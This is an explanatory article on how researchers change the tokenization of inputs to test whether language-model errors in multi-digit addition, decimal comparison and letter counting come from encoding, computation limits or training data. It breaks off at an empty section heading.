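# Tokenization changes as a control in behavioural experiments on language models

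## How text becomes tokens, and why experimenters change the cut

Tokenization cuts text into tokens, the units a language model processes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and the model treats it as a single symbol. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes numbers as input, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, in which every entry has a number.

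Most texts can be split into tokens in more than one way, and researchers use this as an experimental control. When a model adds two long numbers incorrectly or miscounts the letters in a word, they give it the same content in different tokens and check whether its behaviour changes. This helps them tell whether the error comes from how the input is encoded or from what the model has learned or cannot compute.

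### Tokens and their numbers

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the tokenizer of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, turns the text "Hello wor" into two numbers, 9906 for "Hello" and 4191 for " wor". Each number picks out one row in a table of values, and that row enters the network. Training adjusts the values in each row. The toy model in a tutorial, *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), has 65 possible tokens, so its table has 65 rows.

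The number 4191 doesn't indicate the letters w, o and r. A model can learn how its tokens are spelled only indirectly, from patterns in its training text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Broken Tokens?* as a commonly discussed limitation of tokenization, but their experiments suggest that models learn more about the make-up of their tokens than this limitation would lead one to expect.

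Designers could avoid the problem by making every character a token, but the sequences would then be much longer, and longer sequences take more computation in training and in use (Meister, 2026, *TokEval*). A vocabulary of whole words needs a separate entry for every form of every word and has no entry for a new one. Most tokenizers use units between characters and whole words.

### Byte-pair encoding

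Virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation, where systems with a fixed vocabulary had trouble with rare and new words.

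The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson from Hugging Face, which distributes open models, uses a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The lesson stops after three merges, and the fourth row below follows from its counts.

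| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The five words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The pair p + u was initially the second most frequent, with 17 occurrences, but it never became a token because the first two merges used up every u next to a p.

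To cut a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug", which is not in the corpus, becomes "b" and "ug", and "unhug" becomes "un" and "hug". The cut in "unhug" happens to match the parts of the word, but the algorithm does not take word parts into account. "Pun" is one token and "pug" is two only because "pun" was more common in the corpus. A cut that compresses text well may therefore work badly for a particular task, such as arithmetic or spelling.

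Real vocabularies come from the same procedure on a larger scale. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries: 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merges, and one special token that marks the end of a text. Computers store all text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values, so a tokenizer that starts from bytes can encode any string, even one in a script that was absent from its training data.

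### Pretokenization and the leading space

Unrestricted BPE on raw text would form tokens for common phrases and even whole sentences, as *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) points out. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that BPE also wasted vocabulary entries on many versions of common words, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?".

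Designers therefore add an earlier step, pretokenization. A fixed rule splits the text into chunks, or pretokens, that roughly correspond to words, numbers, punctuation marks and stretches of blank space. BPE then works inside each chunk separately, so no token can cross from one chunk into the next. Most tokenizers keep this restriction, but some recent ones allow tokens such as " of the".

Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different types of character, but made an exception for spaces because this improved compression. As a result, the space before a word usually belongs to the word's token. GPT-2's rule splits "Hello, how are you?" into "Hello", ",", " how", " are", " you" and "?". Because the tokens include the spaces, joining them recovers the original text exactly. The tokenizer of BERT, an older model, discards spaces at this stage, and Hugging Face's *Normalization and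 pre-tokenization* shows that a double space in its input cannot be recovered.

Putting the space at the start of a token is a design choice. Sennrich and colleagues instead used a special symbol to mark the end of each word, and *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (2022) tries a version of BPE that keeps spaces out of merges. In models that follow GPT-2's convention, "cat" and " cat" are separate entries, each with its own number and row of values, so adding or omitting a space changes which tokens the model receives.

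Schmidt and colleagues describe the splitting rule for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It tries seven patterns in order at each position in the text and uses the first that fits. When two spaces separate "a" from "b", one space becomes its own chunk and the other attaches to "b". Numbers follow a different pattern, which groups digits in threes from the left, so "1234567" becomes "123", "456" and "7". That pattern cannot include a leading space, so a space before a number becomes its own chunk. These details matter to an experimenter who wants to force a cut, because spaces typed between the letters of "cat" yield "c", " a" and " t", whereas spaces typed between groups of digits become separate tokens.

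### One string, many tokenizations

BPE gives one result for each text, but the vocabulary permits others. Take " cat" with its leading space. A typical vocabulary has an entry for the whole string. It also has entries for the space, for "cat", for "at" and for each letter. Any of the following sequences therefore spells the same four characters, as Zheng and colleagues illustrate:

- " cat"
- " " + "cat"
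- " " + "c" + "at"
- " " + "c" + "a" + "t"

The string " cat" has four characters, with three gaps between them. Each gap may or may not hold a cut, so the string has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tokenizations. If each character is one byte, a string of *n* characters has at most 2^(*n*−1) tokenizations, which is about 550 billion for a sentence of 40 characters. The true number is smaller because every piece must appear in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

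The canonical tokenization of a text is the token sequence that the tokenizer itself produces. A non-canonical tokenization is any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells exactly the same text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines this formally, where decode(*t*) is the text that results from joining the tokens in a sequence *t*. The tokenizations of a string *x* are all the sequences *t* for which decode(*t*) = *x*, and the canonical one is encode(*x*), the tokenizer's output.

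Hayase and colleagues use a simple test to tell the two kinds apart: join the tokens, run the tokenizer on the result, and compare. The sequence " " + "cat" joins to " cat", which the tokenizer turns back into the single token " cat". The two sequences differ, so " " + "cat" is non-canonical. (The literature is untidy here. For Hayase and colleagues a "valid" sequence is a canonical one, while Ghosh and Jyothi call every sequence that spells the text valid.)

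Models normally train only on canonical token sequences. A non-canonical tokenization is therefore unfamiliar input even when the text is ordinary, and one might expect a model to handle it poorly. How poorly has to be measured, and it varies a good deal between models.

### Two ways to change the cut

Re-tokenization means giving the model the same content cut into different tokens. A researcher who runs the model on their own machines can bypass the tokenizer and supply different token IDs for the same string. Zheng and colleagues did this with three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, using both random non-canonical sequences and character-level tokenization, which makes every character its own token. The researcher must also choose how much of the input to re-tokenize. Ghosh and Jyothi re-tokenized the whole prompt, including the instruction and the answer options, but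 left unchanged the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the special tokens that mark the conversation's structure.

The direct method keeps the text identical to the last character, so any difference in the outputs comes from how the text was cut into tokens or from random sampling. However, companies that sell access to closed models commonly accept only text and run the tokenizer themselves, which prevents researchers from choosing the tokens.

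Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, faced this obstacle when they studied addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They got around it with separators, which are spaces, commas or other marks inserted to make the tokenizer cut at that point. Both models group digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes "830", "208" and "0". Because no token in the vocabulary mixes digits with commas, writing 8,302,080 instead makes the commas separate tokens and splits the digits into "8", "302" and "080".

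Adding commas to a number to change its tokenization works on any model that accepts text, but it also changes the string. The commas make the input longer and put the number in a common notation, which may have appeared more often in the training data. Singh and Strouse ran further comparisons to address both complications, for example with "#" in place of the comma.

Experimenters can also train several models that differ only in their tokenizers. This shows how the tokenizer affects a model's development, but it is much more expensive. Re-tokenization keeps a trained model fixed and changes only how its input is split into tokens.

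### Rival explanations of an odd behaviour

If a model often gets long additions wrong, the way its input is encoded may be responsible. The tokens may group the digits of the answer differently from the digits of the numbers being added. There is good evidence that encoding alone can change what a model does. Meister cites a 2025 causal analysis by Lesci and colleagues, which found that a string can become up to 17 times as probable when it has its own vocabulary entry as when it takes two tokens.

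The difficulty may instead be a limit on computation. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation per token, and a long sum may need more than that. Additional tokens allow additional computation, so Singh and Strouse had to consider whether their commas helped simply by letting the model compute more.

The training data could also explain the errors. It may have contained few sums of that length or in that format, and the model may do better on text that resembles its training data. In that case, the model would make errors however the sums were split into tokens, as long as their content remained unusual.

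Finally, a behaviour may express a learned preference or goal. This seems a strained explanation for most arithmetic mistakes, but a natural one for a model that keeps naming the same animal as its favourite. If training has given the model a stable tendency to favour that animal, the tendency should appear across many questions with different wording and tokens.

The four accounts can all be true at once. For instance, an awkward grouping of digits adds work, and the model may fail only because the added work exceeds what it can compute in time. Then both the encoding and the computational limit contribute to the error, and removing either might be enough to prevent it.

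If a behaviour disappears when an experimenter changes only how the text is cut into tokens, the original cut contributed to it. This does not show that the cut was the sole cause, since a more capable model might have handled the same tokens correctly. If the behaviour persists, it does not require that particular cut, but tokenization may still contribute. For example, a model that miscounts the letters of "strawberry" when it receives "straw" + "berry" may miscount them again with "str" + "aw" + "berry", because most of the letters are still inside longer tokens. Experimenters who use separators change more than the cut, so they need a separate control for the inserted marks before drawing either conclusion.

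## Adding long numbers with the digits grouped from the left or from the right

Singh and Strouse tested whether the grouping of digits affects how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add long numbers. Their main results come from the March 2023 versions of these models, which are now old, but the experiment is still worth studying in detail because they also tested several other explanations for their result.

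### One sum in two groupings

Both models use the same tokenizer, which has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. The table shows how the tokenizer groups the digits in one of the problems, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, without and with commas. The table omits the tokens for the commas.

| | Grouped from the left (no commas) | Grouped from the right (commas) |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
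| Second addend | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With right-to-left grouping, the problem splits into three short sums, each of which gives one token of the answer: 80 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other problems a 1 carries over from one group to the next, but the groups still line up.

Left-to-right grouping is less convenient. The tokens 830 and 352 both count ten-thousands, and they add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the tokens after them. This sum has four digits, but a token holds at most three, so the answer begins with 118, which counts hundred-thousands. The remaining 3 becomes the first digit of the next token, 315, whose other two digits come from the sum of 208 and 945. From the second token on, the model must build each token of the answer from two pairs of tokens in the problem.

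The place value of a token also depends on the length of the number. In 8302080 the token 830 counts ten-thousands, but with one more digit at the end it would count hundred-thousands. *IGC* (2025), which describes a way to build a calculator into a language model, discusses the same difficulty in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta that also groups digits from the left. Which token contains the thousands digit, for example, depends on the length of the whole number, and this makes place value harder for a model to learn.

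Singh and Strouse used 90 random problems, ten for each combination of addend lengths from seven to nine digits. At these lengths every addend takes three digit tokens in either grouping. Before each problem, the prompt gave one, two, four or eight solved examples with the same addend lengths and the same format. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, to zero. With eight examples, the models gave the following shares of correct answers:

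| Model (March 2023) | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With eight examples, GPT-3.5 answered 68 of 90 problems correctly without commas and 88 with them. With one example, its accuracy was 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them, so seven more examples closed only a small part of the gap. The later comparisons all use eight examples, the number most favourable to left-to-right grouping.

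### Familiar notation and extra tokens

Commas might also have helped the models simply because they are a familiar way to write numbers. To test this, Singh and Strouse replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash sign, each of which is a single token. The choice of separator made little difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy, even with rarely used forms such as 8#302#080, so the familiarity of commas can't explain most of the gain.

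They also considered whether the model preferred common numbers. OpenAI has not released the training data, so they roughly estimated how common each token is from the order in which BPE created the tokens. When GPT-3.5 made an error under left-to-right grouping, it replaced the correct token with a more common one in 56% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to explain the errors.

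Another possibility was that the commas helped only because extra tokens allow extra computation. Singh and Strouse tested this in two ways:

- They put commas where they preserve the left-to-right grouping, as in 830,208,0. The prompt then had exactly as many tokens as the one with right-to-left grouping.
- They left the numbers alone and typed one or two spaces on each side of the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for right-to-left grouping.

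Neither the misplaced commas nor the added spaces raised accuracy to the level of right-to-left grouping. The misplaced commas often made accuracy worse than using no commas. Numbers rarely appear in this form, and the model sometimes treated them as incomplete and added zeros at the end. The misplaced commas are therefore a weak control on their own, because the strange notation could hide a benefit from the extra tokens. The added spaces avoid that problem, but they put the extra tokens around the signs instead of inside the numbers. Together, the two results make the extra-computation explanation unlikely.

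### Where the errors fall

GPT-3.5 seemed to fail mostly when the answer had more digits than either addend, as in the example above. To check this, Singh and Strouse generated 1,300 new problems, 100 for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths. The answer was longer than both addends in 400 of these problems and the same length as the longer addend in the other 900.

With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 made 56 errors in the 900 problems (about 94% correct) but solved only 33 of the other 400 (8.25%). With right-to-left grouping, it made 25 errors across all 1,300. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems. With left-to-right grouping, the same model scored about 67% on this larger set and 75.6% on the original 90.

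In 600 of the 900 problems, the addends had different lengths, such as seven and eight digits, so left-to-right grouping put their tokens out of line with each other. Even if all 56 errors were among these 600, the model still solved more than 90% of them. It can apparently add numbers whose tokens don't line up with each other, as long as the answer's tokens line up with those of one addend.

In the 400 problems with longer answers, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right. Apart from two responses that were invalid or had the wrong length, every wrong answer had an error in the fourth digit, which is the first digit of the answer's second token. This is the position of the leftover 3 in the example above. The wrong digit was slightly more likely to be close to the correct one, but otherwise the errors varied widely in size.

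Singh and Strouse measured the model's uncertainty about the token at this position by the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. A random choice among ten digits has an entropy of about 2.30. OpenAI's interface gave only the five most probable tokens, so they calculated a lower bound, which was about the same when the model was wrong (2.07) as when it was right (2.06). They suggest that the model may have had the last two digits of the token right and picked the first digit almost at random. That would produce a correct answer about one time in ten, which is close to the observed 8.25%.

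More carrying probably does not explain why the 400 problems with longer answers are harder when the digits are grouped from the left. The same problems require the same carries when commas group the digits from the right, and GPT-3.5 then solved at least 375 of them. Singh and Strouse also compared problems with different numbers of carries, leaving out those 400 for left-to-right grouping, and found no trend in accuracy. This comparison is weaker evidence because the model solved over 90% of the remaining problems, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

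Carrying may still explain a few errors. In both groupings, nearly all the remaining mistakes were off by one in the last digit of a token. When the groups line up, a carry from the next group changes this digit.

### Regrouping the problem or only the answer

Singh and Strouse then tested whether GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits itself. They gave it problems without commas, along with solved examples that repeated each problem with commas before giving the answer. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. With enough examples, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the original problems had commas.

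The benefit might have come from the commas in the answer, so they also tried examples with commas in the answer but not in the problem, and with nothing repeated. This didn't help nearly as much. The answer was now grouped as 11 · 831 · 536, but the problem still appeared only as 830 · 208 · 0 plus 352 · 945 · 6, and these groups don't line up either.

Another experiment did the reverse, with commas in the problem and none in the answer. After one example, only 13.3% of GPT-3.5's answers followed the requested format, and most of the others kept the commas. After eight examples, 98.9% followed it, but accuracy fell. More examples normally help, so this is good evidence that the mismatch between problem and answer caused the drop.

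GPT-3.5 could therefore add numbers of this length and convert one grouping into the other, but it failed when it had to do both without writing the converted problem down. The errors came from an awkward encoding combined with a limit on what the model could work out before producing the next token.

Singh and Strouse repeated the main comparison on later versions. The gap between the groupings was still as large in the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. In GPT-4, the gap was smaller in the June version than in the March version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. They suspect that larger models are better at compensating for the grouping and that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. This is unconfirmed because OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

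### Regrouping the digits without commas

Zheng and colleagues changed the grouping without adding any characters, by supplying the tokens directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the model on 1,000 additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. Llama's tokenizer splits the first number into 849 · 207 · 991 · 3, and they replaced this with 8 · 492 · 079 · 913. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

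This removes the main objection to the comma method. The text was identical in both conditions, so a more familiar notation can't explain the improvement. The problem also had the same number of tokens, because ten digits take four tokens in either grouping. Llama had even trained on numbers grouped from the left, and unfamiliar tokens lowered its accuracy on most of the paper's other tasks.

It is less clear how the regrouping helped. Zheng and colleagues observed that models usually write their output in canonical tokens even when the prompt isn't in them. If Llama wrote the answer to the sample problem as plain digits, its tokens were probably 133 · 693 · 583 · 95, which don't line up with the regrouped addends. GPT-3.5 became less accurate with that kind of mismatch. Llama may have used commas or intermediate steps in its answers, or it may add numbers differently. It still got about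 30% of the problems wrong, so the grouping of the input caused only part of its difficulty.

### How newer models group digits

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models and early versions of Llama give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have tokens for up to three digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) adds Mistral and Gemma 2 to the single-digit models.

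Companies don't always publish the tokenizers of closed models, but their interfaces often report how many tokens a text contains. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) used these counts in *AI-rithmetic* to infer how some of the models group digits. In Gemini 2.5, a number with *d* digits adds *d* tokens, so each digit is probably a separate token. In Claude Opus 4.1, it adds *d*/3 tokens, rounded up, the same as in GPT-4o and GPT-5. The count alone doesn't show whether Claude's groups start from the left or the right, since both directions give the same number of tokens.

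At least one developer has adopted right-to-left grouping. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for using it in the Trinity Large model. The original splitting rule took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so the developers replaced it with a three-stage procedure.

| Tokens for 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and 3, early Llama, probably Gemini 2.5 |
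| 123 · 456 · 7 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 |
| Groups of up to three, direction uncertain | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 1 · 234 · 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

### Whether the effect persists

Bie and colleagues tested addition in models from 2024 and 2025. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model to write only the sum. Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually computed the sum with a short program.

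GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. At those lengths, each addend divides into full three-digit tokens. To find out what went wrong at other lengths, Bie and colleagues looked for misalignment errors, in which a model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one addend by up to ten places. The rate of these errors rose and fell in a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 or Gemma 3, which have single-digit tokens.

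The typical size of the shift also suggests that tokenization is involved. Each model most often misplaced a number by the length of a full digit token, which is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

Tokenization therefore still affected addition in these models, but probably in a different way than in GPT-3.5. When two numbers of equal length have a sum with an extra digit, left-to-right grouping misaligns the answer with the addends at every length, so misalignment alone can't explain why lengths that are multiples of three are easier. The cycle suggests that the shorter token at the end of a number is a separate source of errors. Bie and colleagues varied the length of the numbers but didn't regroup the digits, so their evidence is less direct than that from an experiment with commas.

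Models that use single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model track its position in a number, and that mixing token lengths reduces this benefit.

Many of the remaining errors have no obvious connection to tokens. They occur in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, and the model must decide whether to carry. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind, while GPT-5's were mainly misalignments. In several models, the carrying errors were almost independent of one another. If a model fails at each such column with probability *p*, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 of these columns, so a model that failed at just 1% of them would have an 86% chance of making no such error. GPT-3.5's results showed no effect of carries, but the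 numbers in that experiment had at most nine digits.

### Training with different digit tokens

Re-tokenization can't show what a model would have learned with another tokenizer. Singh and Strouse thought the ideal experiment would be to train the same model several times with different number tokens, but considered this too expensive for academic researchers. Baeumel and colleagues ran a small version, with four-layer models that learned to add three-digit numbers.

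The researchers varied the tokenization of the problem and the answer separately, making a number such as 578 either one token or three, which gave four combinations. They also reversed the order of the digits, so that the units came first and the model could work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones. They trained each version from ten random starting points.

The models that wrote their answers one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while those that produced the whole answer as one token often failed to learn the task well, even when the problem was split into single-digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. A model that outputs 578 as one token has to determine all three digits in a single step, and training gives it no credit for getting two of them right. With single-digit tokens, training corrects each digit separately.

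They conclude that the tokens of the answer matter much more than those of the problem. Their accuracy figures for the five best saved versions of each model support this only in part:

| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

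When the answer was a single token, splitting the problem into digits raised accuracy by more than 13 percentage points. The course of training, however, depended mainly on how the answer was tokenized.

These models are tiny, and nobody knows how large the effect is in a commercial model. If it carries over, regrouping the digits in a prompt can remove only part of the tokenizer's effect, because the model has already learned to produce digits in groups of a certain size. Tokenizer differences also complicate comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that 83 compared models with different digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

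### The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Some language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization. Tokenizers often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and picks 9.11 because 11 is more than 9. If this were the whole explanation, the error should appear whenever a model receives numbers split this way.

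Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found otherwise. He asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and changed only the format around the question. The model was wrong every time when the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:", wrong 95% of the time in Meta's chat format, and right every time in a plain format that ended with "Answer:". Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but at temperature zero, so the repetitions add little to a single run.

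Sandoval also tested other pairs of numbers. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both the plain format and the one with "Q:" and "A:". Since 8.12 also has a two-digit token after the decimal point, such a token is not enough to cause the error. He corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11 by copying part of the model's internal activity from the plain format into the failing one. This didn't work for 10.9 and 10.11, so his more general claims about how the model compares numbers need further testing.

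The tokens could still contribute to the error in the formats where it occurs. A direct test would keep the failing format and supply the digits after the decimal point in 9.11 as two separate tokens. The error could also come from training data, where version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a document comes after section 9.9. A model could learn this order regardless of how its tokenizer splits the numbers.

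## Counting letters when each letter is set apart

Typing spaces between the letters of a word is one of the oldest ways to test whether tokenization causes a language model's spelling errors. In 2020, early users of OpenAI's GPT-3 noticed that it wrote good satire and parody but did badly at rhymes, puns and anagrams, which depend on the letters or sounds inside a word. Some suspected the tokenizer and put spaces between the letters so that the model received each letter as a separate token.

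GPT-3 became much better at anagrams when the letters were separated by spaces, even though the spacing made the input about three times as long. It also solved some letter analogies that it had failed without spaces. Its rhyming hardly improved, even when users spelled the words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which records how words sound.

These were mostly informal trials on small numbers of prompts. The poor rhymes also don't rule out the tokenizer as a cause. GPT-3 learned from text in which nearly every word appeared as its usual tokens, so it may never have learned which words sound alike, and spaces in a prompt couldn't supply that knowledge after training.

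### Four ways to write the same string

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) tests the idea in a controlled experiment, mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to count the letters in random strings of a's and b's. A model is unlikely to have read how many a's there are in a random string of 35 letters, whereas it may have read how many r's there are in "strawberry".

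They generated 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges (10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 40 letters) and wrote every string in four formats. The table shows abbab in each format, with ␣ for a space. It omits tokens that contain no letters.

| Format | Text | Tokens that contain letters |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | abbab | groups of two to four letters, such as abb · ab |
| Spaces | a b b a b | a · ␣b · ␣b · ␣a · ␣b |
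| Commas | a, b, b, a, b | a · ␣b · ␣b · ␣a · ␣b |
| Quoted letters | "a", "b", "b", "a", "b" | a · b · b · a · b |

The vocabulary has an entry for " b", just as it has one for " cat", so the tokenizer merges a space with the letter after it. Adding a comma doesn't prevent this, because the space still comes directly before the letter. In the quoted format, a quotation mark separates the two, so the tokenizer joins the space to the quotation mark and leaves the letter as a separate token. The first letter can be an exception, because there is no space before its opening quotation mark and GPT-4o's tokenizer may join the letter to that mark.

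Zhang and colleagues tested each format with and without a chain of thought. Without it, the model had to give the number directly. In the other condition, the researchers prompted it to go through the string and write a running count after each letter. They call this "supervised" chain of thought because the researchers choose the steps and the model only carries them out. They also switched off the model's tools so it couldn't run a program to count.

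### Written steps and separate letters

GPT-4o mini gave the following percentages of correct answers when it counted the letter a:

| Format | 10–20 letters, no steps | 10–20, steps | 20–30, no steps | 20–30, steps | 30–40, no steps | 30–40, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 30.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 19.4 | 38.6 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
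| Quoted letters | 50.7 | 96.8 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the shortest strings, quoting the letters raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points without steps, and adding steps to the unbroken string raised it by about 16. With both changes, the model reached 96.8%, compared with the roughly 66% it would have reached if the two gains had added up.

Combining the two changes matters even more for the longest strings. Quoting the letters alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and written steps alone lowered it from 6.4% to 2.0%. Together they raised it to 56.1%. Neither change helped much alone, so the errors must have at least two causes. The model had trouble identifying the letters in the string and keeping count when it couldn't write anything down. GPT-3.5 failed at long additions for a similar pair of reasons.

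Zhang and colleagues write that chain of thought improved counting in all cases, but their own figures contradict this for unbroken strings of more than 20 letters. One answer they print suggests why working in steps can reduce accuracy. The string, bbaabbbabbbbbaaabbbb, has 20 letters, including six a's. GPT-4o mini listed the letters one by one, but its list stopped at number 18 and had only two a's where the string has three in a row. It then correctly counted the five a's in its list, so the error came from spelling out the string.

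The errors overall fit this example. When the longest strings were unbroken, every wrong answer was too low, as expected if the model skips letters hidden inside tokens. With quoted letters, the large errors disappeared, and most of the remaining wrong answers were too low by one to three.

Accuracy also depended on the content of the steps. On the longest quoted strings, accuracy for the letter a was 56.1% when the prompt prescribed a running count and 34.9% when it only told the model to think step by step. With the less specific prompt, the model often skipped steps or wrote down something less useful than the current total.

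### How much a model can count in one pass

Zhang and colleagues attribute the need for written steps to the fixed depth of transformers, the architecture of mainstream language models. A transformer processes all the input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Counting *n* apples one by one takes *n* successive updates to a running total. A transformer with *L* layers can update its internal state only *L* times before it produces a token, however long the string is, so it can't count this way when *n* is much larger than *L*.

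Written steps get around the limit because the model reads back each total and computes the next one from it. In theory this lets it count any number of letters, but it must have unlimited room for its steps, the text of each step must preserve everything the next one needs, and the model must know which letters are in each token. The last condition fails for unbroken strings. The drop from 96.8% to 56.1% as quoted strings get longer shows that the conditions don't fully hold for separate letters either.

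The depth argument rules out only one method of counting. A transformer can also count by averaging, because attention can take a weighted average over all the tokens at once. If each a contributes 1 and each b contributes 0, a string of 35 letters with 17 a's has an average of 17/35, or about 0.486, and multiplying by 35 gives the count. According to *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), attention spread evenly over the input simulates counting very naturally. With 18 a's the average would be about 0.514. The gap between the averages for neighbouring counts is 1/*n* in a string of *n* letters, so longer strings require more precision.

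Zhang and colleagues also appeal to a result from complexity theory, which places transformers in a class of circuits called TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives an exact version, which it credits to Merrill and Sabharwal (2023). It makes three assumptions:

- The number of layers is fixed.
- The length of the context is at most a polynomial in the input length *n*.
- The model stores its numbers with O(log *n*) bits, so precision grows slowly with the input.

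A TC⁰ circuit can then compute the result of any single pass through the model. Such circuits have a constant number of layers and at most polynomially many AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and *Ceiling of a Task* points out that this lets a circuit count within one layer. So membership in TC⁰ can't show that transformers are unable to count.

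*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that TC⁰ circuits can't compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. This is wrong, because a TC⁰ circuit can count the ones and check whether the count is odd.

Whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can count without bound depends on the precision it is assumed to have. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that such transformers can't do so if their precision stays constant, but reach TC⁰ if it grows with the input. Size can also limit counting. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a single-layer transformer that counts, but part of the layer must widen in proportion to *n*, so a transformer of fixed size can't use this method accurately on arbitrarily long strings.

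A real model has a fixed size and fixed precision, so it should fail at some length, but the theory doesn't give that length or imply that GPT-4o mini must fail below 40 letters. Zhang and colleagues thought that models of GPT-4's size had enough layers to count to about ten internally. The experiment is better evidence of a limit, because accuracy without steps fell to about 8% for quoted strings of 30 to 40 letters. That limit may come from training as much as from depth, since transformers usually fail to learn the counting methods that are possible in theory.

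### What the separators may add

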